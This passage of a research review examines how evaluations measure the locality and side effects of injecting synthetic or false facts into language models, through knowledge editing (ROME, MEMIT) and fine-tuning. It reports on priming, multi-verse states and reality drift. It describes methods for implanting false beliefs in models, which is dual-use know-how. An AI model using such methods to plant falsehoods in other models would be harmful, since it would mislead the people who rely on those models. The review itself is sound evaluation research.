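- The paraphrase score is the same measure on reworded prompts.
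- The neighbourhood score uses other subjects for whom the old answer is true, such as Montesquieu, and gives the share of cases in which the model still prefers French to English.

The first two are target scores and the third is a control score. Meng and colleagues combine the three with a harmonic mean, so one low score sharply lowers the result.

The new controls revealed a large side effect of ordinary fine-tuning. On GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, fine-tuning scored 100% on efficacy, 96.6% on paraphrases and 10.3% on neighbours, down from 83.0% on neighbours before editing. Each test is a choice between two answers, so a model with no preference would score about 50%. The fine-tuned model scored far lower because it had come to favour English for people who spoke French, much like the imaginary model that recommends Hoibalbali for every disease. The harmonic mean of its three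 scores is 25.5, while their ordinary average is 69. ROME scored 99.9%, 99.1% and 78.9% on the same three tests.

This is some of the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can fail to stay local, but the training differed a lot from that in the Hoibalbali experiment. Meng and colleagues trained a single layer on one false statement at a time, each contradicting something the model knew. Davidson and colleagues trained all the weights on 150 compatible facts, with ten sentences for each.

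Malaria in the Hoibalbali test corresponds roughly to a neighbour of an edited fact, because it is another disease and Davidson and colleagues ask about the same relation. In this respect, their controls follow the lesson of CounterFact and are more demanding than random trivia would be.

### Mentioning the fact first

A year after CounterFact, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, added a mention of the edited subject to its control prompts and got very different results. They found that an edited fact could be "loud", meaning that mentioning its subject could change the model's answer to an unrelated prompt. For example, they used ROME to change the Louvre's location to Rome in a small GPT-2 model. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre, followed by "Obama was born in", the model continued with "Rome".

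They tested this systematically by placing the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. Instead of "The native language of Montesquieu is", the model had to complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". They call this version CounterFact+. The next table gives the neighbourhood scores for GPT-J. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads each change over several layers, and constrained fine-tuning limits how much any weight can change.

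| Version of GPT-J | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

On the original prompts, the three edited models score almost as well as the unedited one. With the extra sentence, ROME and MEMIT do much worse. Editing doesn't explain the whole drop, because the unedited model also loses 20 points. A model is more likely to output the word "English" when it has just appeared in the prompt. Beyond those 20 points, ROME loses another 26 and MEMIT another 22, but constrained fine-tuning loses only 5. The ranking also changes, from MEMIT scoring best of the three on the original prompts to constrained fine-tuning scoring best with the extra sentence. However, constrained fine-tuning was the worst of the three at carrying the edit over to reworded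 prompts.

This situation is realistic, since someone who has been discussing Blue Striped Axzazari with a chatbot may well go on to ask about malaria. Davidson and colleagues' verification controls partly cover it because the question includes "Hoibalbali", but their generation control does not because it contains neither invented name. The researchers could easily add a version that began "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali" and then asked for the cure for malaria. Because even the unedited GPT-J lost 20 points, they would also have to test the model on this version before training, to see how much of any intrusion came from the prompt itself.

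Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had a second complaint. CounterFact compares the probabilities of only two answers. After the Louvre edit, the model also became more inclined to say "Vatican", which a comparison of "Paris" with "Rome" can't reveal. They therefore added a measure that covers every possible next word, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

sum over words w of P(w) × log(P(w) / P*(w)).

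P(w) is the probability of the word before the edit and P*(w) the probability after it. The sum is zero if the probabilities are unchanged and grows as they diverge. With the edited statement in front, the sum rose by a factor of about 5 for ROME and about 11 for MEMIT, but only 1.6 for constrained fine-tuning.

### Comparing a model with itself

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) have since based a broader criticism on comparing a model with its own earlier version. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, they argue that locality depends on whether the edit changed an answer and has little to do with whether the answer is true. For example, GPT-2 XL wrongly called the physicist Robert Millikan an astronomer. After Meng and colleagues used ROME to make the model say that Pierre Curie's field was medicine, it still called Millikan an astronomer. The edit was local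 in this case because it left the answer unchanged, even though the answer was wrong.

Many editing benchmarks score controls against a fixed list of true answers. Liu and colleagues took 2,000 control questions from one of them, zsRE, and put them to an unedited Llama 3 model with eight billion weights. Only about 33% of its answers agreed with the list. For the other two thirds, the benchmark was testing whether editing preserved knowledge that the model had never shown. Even when the model agreed with the list, its wording matched the listed answer exactly in only 0.5% of cases. For example, it might write "MIT" where the list had "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

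The other common method is the two-way comparison from CounterFact, and Liu and colleagues found it too lenient. They made 2,000 edits to the Llama model at once, using MEMIT, and varied the strength of a penalty that is meant to protect other knowledge. To measure the real change, they recorded how often the model's most likely next token after a control question was the same as before the edits. These are their results in per cent:

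| Version of the model | Prefers the old answer to the injected one | Same most likely next token as before |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3 | 100 |
| Edited, strongest penalty | 89.7 | 95.4 |
| Edited, usual penalty | 87.7 | 76.8 |
| Edited, weakest penalty | 87.1 | 74.1 |

In the first column, even careless editing lowers the score by about two points. In the second, it changes a quarter of the model's first choices. The two-way comparison registers a change only if the model switches to the injected answer, so the score stays the same if the model switches to some third answer. The generation control in the Hoibalbali test has the same weakness, so its line could stay flat even if the model's answers about real diseases changed a good deal.

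Liu and colleagues also ranked ten editing methods by how well they preserved other knowledge, once on CounterFact-style questions and once on zsRE. With the conventional scores, the two rankings were almost unrelated (an average correlation of 0.10, where 1 means the same order). With the before-and-after measures, the average correlation was 0.82. If side effects are a real property of a method, the order should be roughly the same on both sets of questions, so this result is a good argument for the before-and-after measures.

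The newer measures probably overstate the loss of knowledge. They look only at the first token after the question, and a model can begin its reply differently but still give the same answer. On zsRE, the share of unchanged first tokens fell to 43.6% at the usual penalty, while the share of exact matches with the listed answers rose from 0.2% to 5.2%. One plausible explanation is that 2,000 edits in question-and-answer form taught the model to reply with a bare name instead of a sentence. That would change nearly every first token without harming the model's knowledge. Liu and colleagues accept that the first token doesn't capture everything about an answer.

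For synthetic facts, a sensible compromise would be to ask the model for the cure for malaria before and after training and have a grader judge whether the two answers mean the same thing. Some answers will differ for reasons unrelated to the injected facts, so the test would need a baseline, such as a second copy of the model trained on the same amount of neutral text. Any extra change in the first copy could then be attributed to the injected facts. This would detect the switch from artemisinin to an antibiotic without a list of true answers.

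### Letting the model write its own answer

Some editing benchmarks also produce target scores that are too high because they use teacher forcing. At each step, the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens of a name and checks only whether the model predicts the next one. For the drug in the running example, the tester would give the model "Hoibalb" and credit it for "ali". *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), one of several recent papers to object to this, compares teacher forcing with free generation, in which the model continues from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. Every editing method did worse under free generation, and the weaker methods' scores fell most.

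Teacher forcing also distorts control scores, because it gives the model the correct earlier tokens of an answer when it predicts the next one. Given "Massachusetts", for example, a model can add "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. In the zsRE experiment by Liu and colleagues, the unedited Llama model got 37.6% of tokens right on questions where its own answer differed from the listed answer, nearly as many as the 40.6% on questions where the two agreed.

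Davidson and colleagues avoid this problem because their models write out a full answer and the grader looks for the whole name. Knowledge-editing papers still differ in what they measure. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) responds directly to the criticism by adopting free generation as a core measure. *MuEdit* (2026), which appeared two months later, keeps the older definition of locality, the accuracy of the model's top prediction on prompts unrelated to the edit.

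### Changing the question instead of the subject

All the controls so far change whom or what the question is about. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, kept the subject and changed the meaning. They edited models so that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English, then had them complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The edited models still tended to answer "English". All nine editing methods they tried failed this way on all four datasets.

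They then negated the edit, writing "is not English" into the model. It still tended to output "English", with or without "not" in the test prompt. The edits seem to have tied the name Darrieux to the word "English" largely regardless of the words between them. When the researchers asked whether the edited statement was true or false, all the methods did much worse than on the usual test, where the model only has to produce the new answer.

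These methods find where in the network a small change is most effective at making the model produce the new answer, so they may be unusually prone to such shortcuts. Fine-tuning on ten varied sentences could well teach the relation better. The Hoibalbali test also includes two versions of each verification query, which gives some protection against shortcuts because a model that ignored the difference between "correct" and "incorrect" would score only 50%.

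But all eight queries concern the same relation. Davidson and colleagues ask what cures Blue Striped Axzazari, but not what causes it, who discovered it or which drug makes it worse. A model that had learned only that the two names go together might answer "Hoibalbali" to any of these questions. It would still produce the right cure, accept the right pair and reject Hoibalbali for malaria, and so answer every target and control query correctly.

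## What happens to target and control accuracy as training proceeds?

Davidson and colleagues found that control scores stayed close to their starting values through all three phases (acquisition, continued training and updating). Target scores changed a lot, and generation and verification scores often did not change together.

| Phase | Target generation | Target verification | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
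| Acquisition | Rises | Rises earlier | Nearly flat |
| Continued training | Collapses | Falls slowly, then levels off | Nearly flat |
| Updating | Switches to the new answer | Accepts the new answer and still accepts the old one | Nearly flat |

The published results are curves without the underlying values, so the order and shape of the changes are clear but the exact percentages are not.

### Recognising the cure before naming it

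In every model, accuracy at verifying the synthetic facts improved before accuracy at generating them. Partway through learning the facts, a model could often verify that Hoibalbali was the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari but could hardly ever produce the name. The gap narrowed as both scores approached their limits, which happened faster in larger models. Phi-4 Mini, with 3.8 billion weights, still had a gap when training ended.

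The two scores differ even before training, because guessing earns 50% on verification and almost nothing on generation. But guessing doesn't explain the whole difference. Davidson and colleagues report that with too little training, verification can be well above chance while generation is still near zero.

They suggest that the difference comes from what each query requires. Verification usually comes down to a choice between "True" and "False". To generate a name, the model has to get every token right in turn, so the probability of the whole name is a product:

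P(name) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

If "Hoibalbali" takes five tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.7, it will produce the full name only about 17% of the time. A weak association between the drug and the disease might therefore be enough for the model to give the right verdict but not to produce the right name.

Training loss, the usual indicator of progress, measures how improbable the training sentences are under the model. It can fall steadily while the gap opens, peaks and closes, so someone who watched only the loss could stop training when the model accepted Hoibalbali as the cure but could not yet produce the name.

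The flat control scores are most informative while the models are learning the injected facts. The models learned to accept Hoibalbali for Blue Striped Axzazari without also accepting it for malaria, so indiscriminate agreement does not explain the rise in their target scores. The evidence is weaker for Phi-4 Mini's generation score, because a model that seldom produces the injected names has fewer chances to give them in answer to the wrong question.

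### A model with no earlier training

The open models had already been trained on trillions of tokens before fine-tuning introduced Hoibalbali. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model with 44 million weights from scratch on invented biographies of, by default, 64,000 people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The researchers held back some sentence templates for each person, so they could test the model on wording that had not been used for that person in training.

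Learning went through three stages. The model first learned which values were possible for each attribute. For example, it narrowed a person's degree subject to 100 options but gave each a probability of about 1%. Its performance then plateaued for a long time before it began to connect particular people with particular subjects. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

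Zucchet and colleagues studied the plateau by looking at attention, the part of the network that carries information from one word to another. They saved a model's attention patterns at different points in training and used them in a second model trained from scratch. With patterns from after the plateau, the second model had no plateau. The first model had apparently spent the plateau learning to use a person's name to look up the attributes, before it could store many of them.

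Davidson and colleagues' models had presumably developed such a mechanism in their original training, so the early gap between verification and generation differs from this plateau. The plateau was also easier to see than the gap, because Zucchet and colleagues measured the loss only on the words that stated an attribute. The loss on a whole training sentence also falls when the model gets better at predicting the ordinary words around the names, which may help to hide the gap.

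The small model began to hallucinate at the same time as it began to learn facts. When Zucchet and colleagues tested it on 16,000 people who had never appeared in training, it no longer spread its probability evenly over the possible answers. It was overconfident in wrong answers, though less confident than it was about people in its training data. A model that has learned about Hoibalbali could similarly start making up cures for other unfamiliar diseases. Davidson and colleagues' controls would not show this, because they cover only real diseases.

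Fine-tuning the small model on new people sharply reduced its performance on the original people within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The drop was larger when there were more new people. Mixing the old biographies back into the training text helped the model recover, but did not prevent the initial drop.

Two further tests point to changes in the model's stored associations as the cause. Attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, which suggests that the model could still look people up. Zucchet and colleagues also reproduced the main pattern in a tiny network with no attention layers, trained only to match random keys with values. By contrast, further training on people the model had already seen, but rarely, raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70% without a comparable drop elsewhere.

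The controls for Hoibalbali would not detect losses of this kind, but the eight open models may not have had them. Those models are about 70 to 320 times larger than the one Zucchet and colleagues used, and they learned 150 facts at learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7 × 10⁻⁶. Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned on data about thousands of people in some runs, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵.

### After training moves on to other facts

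Davidson and colleagues continued training on about 1,000 sentences from T-REx, a collection of facts drawn from Wikipedia. These sentences contained about as many tokens as the ones about the synthetic facts. They switched to the new text at four points, which they describe as 0, 3, 6 and 12 epochs after acquisition.

Accuracy at generating the synthetic facts collapsed in every model. Verification accuracy declined more gradually and then levelled off. It settled higher in larger models and in models trained longer on the synthetic facts before the switch. Many models that could no longer answer "Hoibalbali" when asked for the cure could presumably still recognise it.

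Control accuracy again stayed flat. There was little chance of it changing, because a model that has forgotten Hoibalbali can pass the controls as easily as one that never learned the name. In this phase, steady control scores mainly show that the models could still answer questions in the required format without agreeing with everything.

Even at the reduced learning rates of this phase, training made the synthetic facts impossible to retrieve with an open question. The controls do not show that newly injected facts are more fragile than old ones, because wrong answers about malaria can pass them.

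The loss on the original sentences rose as generation collapsed, which suggests that the sentences had become less probable. In the twenty-fact experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, forgotten statements kept much of their gain in probability. The two results are compatible because the loss can rise without returning to its value before training.

O'Neill and colleagues also examined the model's wrong answers about forgotten facts and found that 225 of 327 contained material from a fact it had learned later. For example, a model asked about one invented substance might describe another. The controls for Hoibalbali could not detect an equivalent intrusion because they test for the synthetic answer. A T-REx fact in the wrong place would count as a pass on a control query and as an ordinary mistake on a target query.

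How much a model forgets depends heavily on the text that comes next. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more, using either one repeated statement or 24 varied examples at each stage. These are the percentages of questions about the first fact that the model answered correctly at the end:

| Training for the first fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
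| Repeated statement | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

How the model had learned the first fact made no clear difference, but training on varied examples of the later facts preserved about five times as much as repeating a single sentence. The researchers acknowledge that this could be because repetition changes the weights more in total. Either way, Davidson and colleagues found the collapse with one set of later sentences at particular learning rates, and generation might have lasted longer with different text.

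A similar split between recall and recognition appears after fine-tuning for a specialist subject. *Knowing but Not Saying*, a 2026 paper, reports that training improved answers in the target subject, but the share of exact matches on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test with open questions, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. Scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. The open and multiple-choice tests cover different facts, so this comparison is looser than asking for the same fact, such as the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari, in both formats.

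### When the old cure remains acceptable

In the updating phase, Davidson and colleagues rewrote all the training sentences with new answers. Sentences that had given Hoibalbali as the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari now gave a different invented drug. The models learned to name the new drug and practically stopped naming Hoibalbali. But they were in the multi-verse state, where they still said yes when asked whether Hoibalbali was the cure and also said yes to the new drug.

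The controls could not have revealed it, as a comparison of two models shows. Suppose one has fully replaced the old answer and the other is in a multi-verse state:

| Question | Full replacement | Multi-verse state |
|---|---|---|
| What cures Blue Striped Axzazari? | The new drug | The new drug |
| Does the new drug cure it? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the new drug cure malaria? | No | No |
| Does Hoibalbali cure malaria? | No | No |
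| Does Hoibalbali cure Blue Striped Axzazari? | No | Yes |

The models differ only on the last question, which pairs the old answer with the original disease. The control queries do not cover this case because they pair an invented drug with a real disease, and the updated target queries do not cover it because they test the new answer. The failure shows up only if the experimenter keeps asking about the old fact and changes the expected reply from "yes" to "no".

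Using the old answer as the wrong proposal would make the verification score register the problem. A model that always accepts both drugs gets

U_V = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5,

which is no better than guessing. Yet the same model would get a perfect score if the wrong proposals came only from the malaria question.

Davidson and colleagues expected something like this, because none of the new sentences states that Hoibalbali has stopped being the cure. Generation can still change, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so when training makes the new drug's name more likely, other names become less likely. In verification, the two drugs don't compete, because the model answers a separate yes-or-no question about each. To reject Hoibalbali, the model would have to infer that the new sentences were meant to replace the earlier ones.

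Accepting both answers might be reasonable for this fact, because the original training sentence calls Hoibalbali "a cure", and a disease can have more than one. Accepting both is clearly an error only when the relation allows a single answer, such as the current leader of a party, or when the text says that the old answer no longer applies. A fairer test would separate single-answer relations from those that allow several answers.

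Old answers can persist in generation too, at least for real facts. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) tested a four-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on reworded questions after single updates. With LoRA, the model still gave the outdated answer 9.8% of the time on CounterFact and 6.8% on zsRE. The paper's own method reduced these rates to 1.3% and 2.2%. The old answers may have appeared many times in the model's original training data, whereas the old answer about Blue Striped Axzazari was learned from only ten sentences. This could explain why Hoibalbali disappeared more completely from open answers.

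*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) describes a related problem with changes in medical guidance. Some answers keep outdated advice, and others mix old and new. Outdated advice persisted more for some kinds of revision than for others, and the paper suggests that a change to an existing recommendation may be harder to absorb than new guidance. Such a change might alter only the strength of the recommendation or the patients it covers, leaving most of the old wording in place.

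### From invented facts to deployed models

Three features of the synthetic experiments limit how far their results generalize. The questions need only one fact and no further reasoning, the training sentences are unusually clean and dense, and the model learns the facts after its original training. Davidson and colleagues think the clean sentences make their estimate of the gap between verification and generation conservative. The locality results may not be conservative, because if messier text needs more repetition to teach the same fact, it could also cause more changes elsewhere in the model.

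The researchers therefore looked for the same patterns in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, OpenAI's and Google's flagship models at the time. They could not control these models' training data, so they used subjects that receive different amounts of coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores, and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. Each model had to give the right figure, accept a true one and reject an altered one.

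The results followed the order seen in acquisition. With very little coverage, the models could neither state nor verify a figure. With more coverage, they first got better at verifying figures, and with heavy coverage they could do both. They tended to reach that last stage on recent events and share prices, but never fully did on lottery numbers. The same order appeared across subjects and years, which would be hard to explain if training exposure played no part, although coverage is only a rough measure of that exposure.

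These are the average scores over the three subjects, in per cent, with the models set to low reasoning effort:

| Model | States the right answer | Accepts a true one | Rejects a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 82 | 64 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30 | 71 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 82 | 83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 89 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 78 | 56 |

The smaller Gemini models lost more of their ability to reject false figures than to accept true ones. Averaging accuracy on true and false figures would partly hide this difference. Accepting a false figure is the same kind of error as accepting Hoibalbali for malaria, but here it comes from a general tendency to agree rather than from an injected fact.

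Raising GPT 5.4 mini's reasoning effort from low to medium did not close the gap. The model accepted more true figures (91%, up from 71%) but rejected fewer false ones (43%, down from 54%). Its ability to state the right answer barely changed.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit from reasoning. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and first checked whether each model could complete the original passage, as a sign that it had stored the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but, without reasoning, failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. In models designed for reasoning, turning reasoning on recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

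That study compared no reasoning with some, while Davidson and colleagues compared low effort with medium. Much of the benefit may come from the first few steps of reasoning. Wikipedia facts also give a model more to reason from than a basketball score does. Recalling a band's early career might help it recall the club where the band first played, but little would help it recall the exact score of one game among thousands. The open models in the Hoibalbali experiment already wrote out some reasoning before they answered, so it is unclear how much they would gain from more.

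### Two fans and one basketball game

Davidson and colleagues use a dispute about a game from 2013 to show what the gap means for users. Alice remembers the right score and Bob a wrong one. For games of that period, GPT 5.4 gives the right score 50% of the time when asked directly. It accepts a true score with probability 0.80 and rejects a false one with probability 0.88. If the two verdicts are independent, there are four possible outcomes when Alice and Bob each ask it to check their own version:

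| Verdict | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only Alice is right | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Only Bob is right | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Both are right | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Neither is right | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

Asking the model to check both proposed scores therefore works much better than asking it for the score, although it helps that one of the proposed scores is correct. When the model accepts only one score, that score is Alice's about 97% of the time. But in more than a quarter of disputes, it accepts both or neither, which leaves the dispute unresolved.

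The verdicts may well not be independent. A model with little information about a game might tend to accept any plausible score for it, or to reject any. Without assuming independence, the chance that it accepts both scores could be anywhere from 0 to 12%. The chance that it upholds only Alice would then be between 68% and 80%, and only Bob between 0 and 12%. Alice's advantage is large across the whole range, but the 2.4% figure for Bob is much less certain. These ranges also leave out the sampling error in the original rates, which is about five or six percentage points.

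### The song from the week before

Davidson and colleagues looked for a multi-verse state in deployed models using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly ranking of popular songs in the United States. Only one song holds a given position in a given week, so accepting two would be a mistake. The researchers proposed some wrong songs chosen at random from that week's top ten, and others that had held the same position one, three or five weeks earlier or later.

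Both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were worse at rejecting songs that had held the same position in a nearby week than at rejecting random songs. The effect was largest at a distance of one week and shrank as the distance approached five weeks. After controlling for the year and the distance in weeks, the odds of a correct rejection were roughly 40% lower for songs from nearby weeks. For example, a model that rejected 80% of random songs would reject about 70% of these songs.

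Davidson and colleagues interpret this as a residual multi-verse state, but confusion about dates could produce much the same result. Each chart position belongs to a particular week, so last week's number one is still the correct answer for last week, and the model may be mixing up neighbouring weeks. Gemini 3 Flash made the error about equally often with earlier and later songs, which fits date confusion better, because a song from the following week cannot be an outdated answer. GPT 5.4 was more likely to accept songs from earlier weeks, as expected if it still held old answers. But published charts usually also list each song's position in the previous week, which could bias the model towards earlier songs too.

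## Do injected facts turn up where they do not belong?

In several other experiments, injected material has turned up in answers to unrelated questions, or the model has lost knowledge it had before. Most of these experiments used false facts or far more text than Davidson and colleagues did, and they tested the models with different questions.

### The colour of sand

Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, wrote five paragraphs that contradict common knowledge and trained PaLM, a Google model with eight billion weights, on one at a time. Each paragraph contained a few keywords that made no sense in their context. One was "79", given as how many million years ago mammals came to Earth. After training, the model also produced 79 when completing sentences about how fast mammals run, how far they travelled and how much DNA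 they have.

Sun and colleagues call this priming, a psychology term for the way one experience affects a person's response to the next. To check whether the repeated number alone could cause it, they also trained the model on two other versions of each paragraph with the same keywords. The mundane version used the keywords in a context that suited them, and the jumbled version put the words of the false paragraph in random order. Both caused much less priming than the false paragraph. The comparison covers only five facts and three test prompts, so it is better evidence that priming happens than of how common it is.

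The model also remembered the false paragraphs longest. After seeing one as few as ten times, it could still fill in some of the keywords 10,000 training steps later, but it forgot the mundane and jumbled versions much sooner. The Hoibalbali fact may behave more like a mundane paragraph, because it is new but not false. This would fit how quickly the model forgot it in continued training, although filling in a keyword from the text before it is easier than answering an open question.

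In a much larger study, *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) generated 1,320 texts, each with one of twelve keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. The texts ranged from true facts, through stories and falsehoods, to scrambled words. One text associated joy with the colour vermilion. After learning this text, a model described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

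To measure this, the researchers used prompts on the same theme as the keyword, such as "The color of the sand typically is". Their priming score is

S_prime = average over prompts of [P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt)].

P_before and P_after are the probabilities of the keyword before and after training, and a score of 1 means no change on average. If the probability of "vermilion" after the sand prompt rises from 0.0001 to 0.02, that prompt contributes 200 to the average.

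A score can be high even when the keyword appears too rarely for anyone to notice. A rise in the keyword's probability from one in a billion to one in a million contributes 1,000, but the model would still practically never produce the word. Sun and colleagues therefore also let a model continue the prompts freely, and found that the keyword appeared more often when scores were higher.

They then compared eight properties of each text, including its length, readability and overall probability under the model, to find one that could predict the score before training. The best predictor was the probability the model assigned to the keyword where it appeared in the new text. Learning a text caused priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and very little when it was above. The pattern held in models from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families.

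To test whether surprise caused the priming, the researchers rewrote the texts that had produced the most of it so that each led up to its keyword more gradually. The keyword became less surprising and the priming fell, although the model still learned the original text. This is good evidence that surprise causes priming, but the rewritten texts also differed from the originals in other ways.

The relationship between surprise and priming appeared after very little training. In the main experiments, the new text was one of the eight texts in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches. When the researchers presented it only once in every 20 batches, the relationship was already clear after three presentations. Two texts on different themes, learned at the same time, each caused as much priming as they did alone. The relationship between surprise and priming was much weaker when the researchers put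 the text in the prompt instead of training on it.

Priming mostly stayed within a theme. Learning about vermilion changed answers about the colour of other things, and had a much weaker effect on answers about countries or jobs. A control query on a distant subject could therefore miss most of the priming. Malaria is a suitable choice in this respect.

The cause is unclear. Learning a surprising word takes a larger change in its probability, which might also make the word more likely in other prompts. In PaLM 2, priming did rise with memorization of the text over the first five training steps, but in Gemma and Llama it did not. Sun and colleagues have no explanation for the difference.

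### Mistakes about facts the model already knew

The priming score follows a single injected word, so it does not capture collateral damage.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied the share of fine-tuning questions whose answers the model did not know. The model learned these answers much more slowly than those that agreed with its existing knowledge. As it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate (to give false answers that its existing knowledge should have prevented) rose linearly. Kaplan and colleagues confirmed the basic result two years later.

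Later work has revised the view of which new facts do the most harm. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented a set of people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on some of these people, so that they knew exactly which facts it had learned. They then fine-tuned it on questions and tested it on people it had already learned about who were not in those questions.

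The researchers trained one copy of the model only on questions about familiar people. For other copies, they replaced all the questions of one type, such as those about universities, with questions about unfamiliar people. Replacing the university questions cut accuracy on familiar people's universities by more than half. Accuracy also fell on the other three types of question and on a separate set of questions about real entities. The drop was larger for the real entities than for the other three types, probably because the training still included familiar examples of those types.

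Dang and colleagues next replaced between 5% and 100% of the questions of one type with unfamiliar ones. When they kept the remaining familiar questions, accuracy fell slowly at first and then sharply once unfamiliar ones dominated. When they removed the remaining familiar questions, accuracy fell steeply even at the lowest shares. A small number of unfamiliar universities lowered accuracy far more if the training contained no familiar ones. Some of this fall could come from less practice with questions about universities. Training a copy of the model without university questions would show how much.

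The damage also spread from one type of task to another. The researchers taught new facts through reasoning exercises, such as asking which broader field a person's subject belonged to. Accuracy then fell more on simple questions about familiar people than on other reasoning exercises, even those about the same attribute.

These results raise concerns about the Hoibalbali dataset, which has only one new fact for each relation. Its only training sentences about a drug curing a disease concern Hoibalbali, and none mention familiar drugs. This arrangement did the most damage in Dang and colleagues' experiments. However, their models learned from questions, while Davidson and colleagues' models learned from statements, which might disturb question answering less. The generation control can't settle this because it doesn't detect collateral damage.

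### Statements near the false one

A falsehood about cakes could also change what a model holds true about other things. One way to examine this without relying on its answers is a probe, a simple formula that reads the model's activations, the numbers passing between its layers as it processes a sentence. The probe finds the direction that separates true sentences from false ones:

P(true) = σ(w · a), with w = mean activation for true sentences − mean activation for false sentences.

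Here a is the activation for the sentence under test, and the function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

A researcher applied this to two Llama 3 models, with three and eight billion weights, after they had undergone SDF on false facts that Wang and colleagues had used. One set of documents described the wrong way to bake cakes, another the discovery of a new dwarf planet, and the third a world where the results of mathematical expressions depend on location. Each set contained 40,000 to 80,000 documents. For each false fact, the researcher tested 20 statements that the fact would make more likely, their 20 negations, and 20 controls, such as a claim about how long sloths can hold their breath.

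In the smaller model, the control statements shifted along with the related ones. In the larger model, they mostly did not shift, so its learning was more local by this measure.

Both models became worse at separating 40 simple true and false statements, such as whether the Great Wall of China is in China. In the larger model, the average gap between the probe's values for true and false statements fell from 0.88 before training to 0.78 after the cake documents, 0.73 after the dwarf planet documents and 0.67 after the mathematics documents. Most of the change came from true statements, whose values fell from 0.90 to between 0.70 and 0.83. In the smaller model, the values for false statements rose instead.

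Training on ordinary mathematics problems reduced the gap between true and false to 0.75, almost as much as training on the false facts did on average, while training on two sets of conversations left it nearly unchanged. Much of the drop may therefore come from the unusual subject or style of the text, and it is not good evidence that learning one falsehood blurs the difference between true and false in general. Fitting a new probe after training did not remove the drop, so a mismatch between the old probe and the trained model does not fully explain it.

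### Is tavoxidine a real drug?

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, devised a test of whether a model can still tell real things from fictional ones. The prompt reads "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", and the researchers compare the probabilities of the two possible next words:

p = P("real") / [P("real") + P("fictional")].

The researchers average p over several wordings. Reality separation is the average p for real things minus the average p for things that do not exist. Some of the nonexistent things are famous fictions, such as the Millennium Falcon, and others are names that the researchers made up and never used in training, such as tavoxidine. They call a fall in reality separation "reality drift."

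Sutradhar and Roger ran the test on 25 copies of a Qwen 3 model with eight billion weights. Each copy had trained once on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. The researchers matched each nonexistent thing with a real one of the same type, such as the made-up mineral orrenite with olivine, using 24 pairs for made-up things and 24 for famous fictions.

| Pairs | Model | Average p, real things | Average p, nonexistent things | Separation |
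|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up names | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Made-up names | After SDF | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Famous fictions | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Famous fictions | After SDF | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |

The models remained just as sure that olivine, a real mineral, exists, but they became much more willing to accept that orrenite, one of 24 made-up names, does too. None of those names was related to the false facts in the documents. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning did not change beyond the noise, so a routine check would have missed this.

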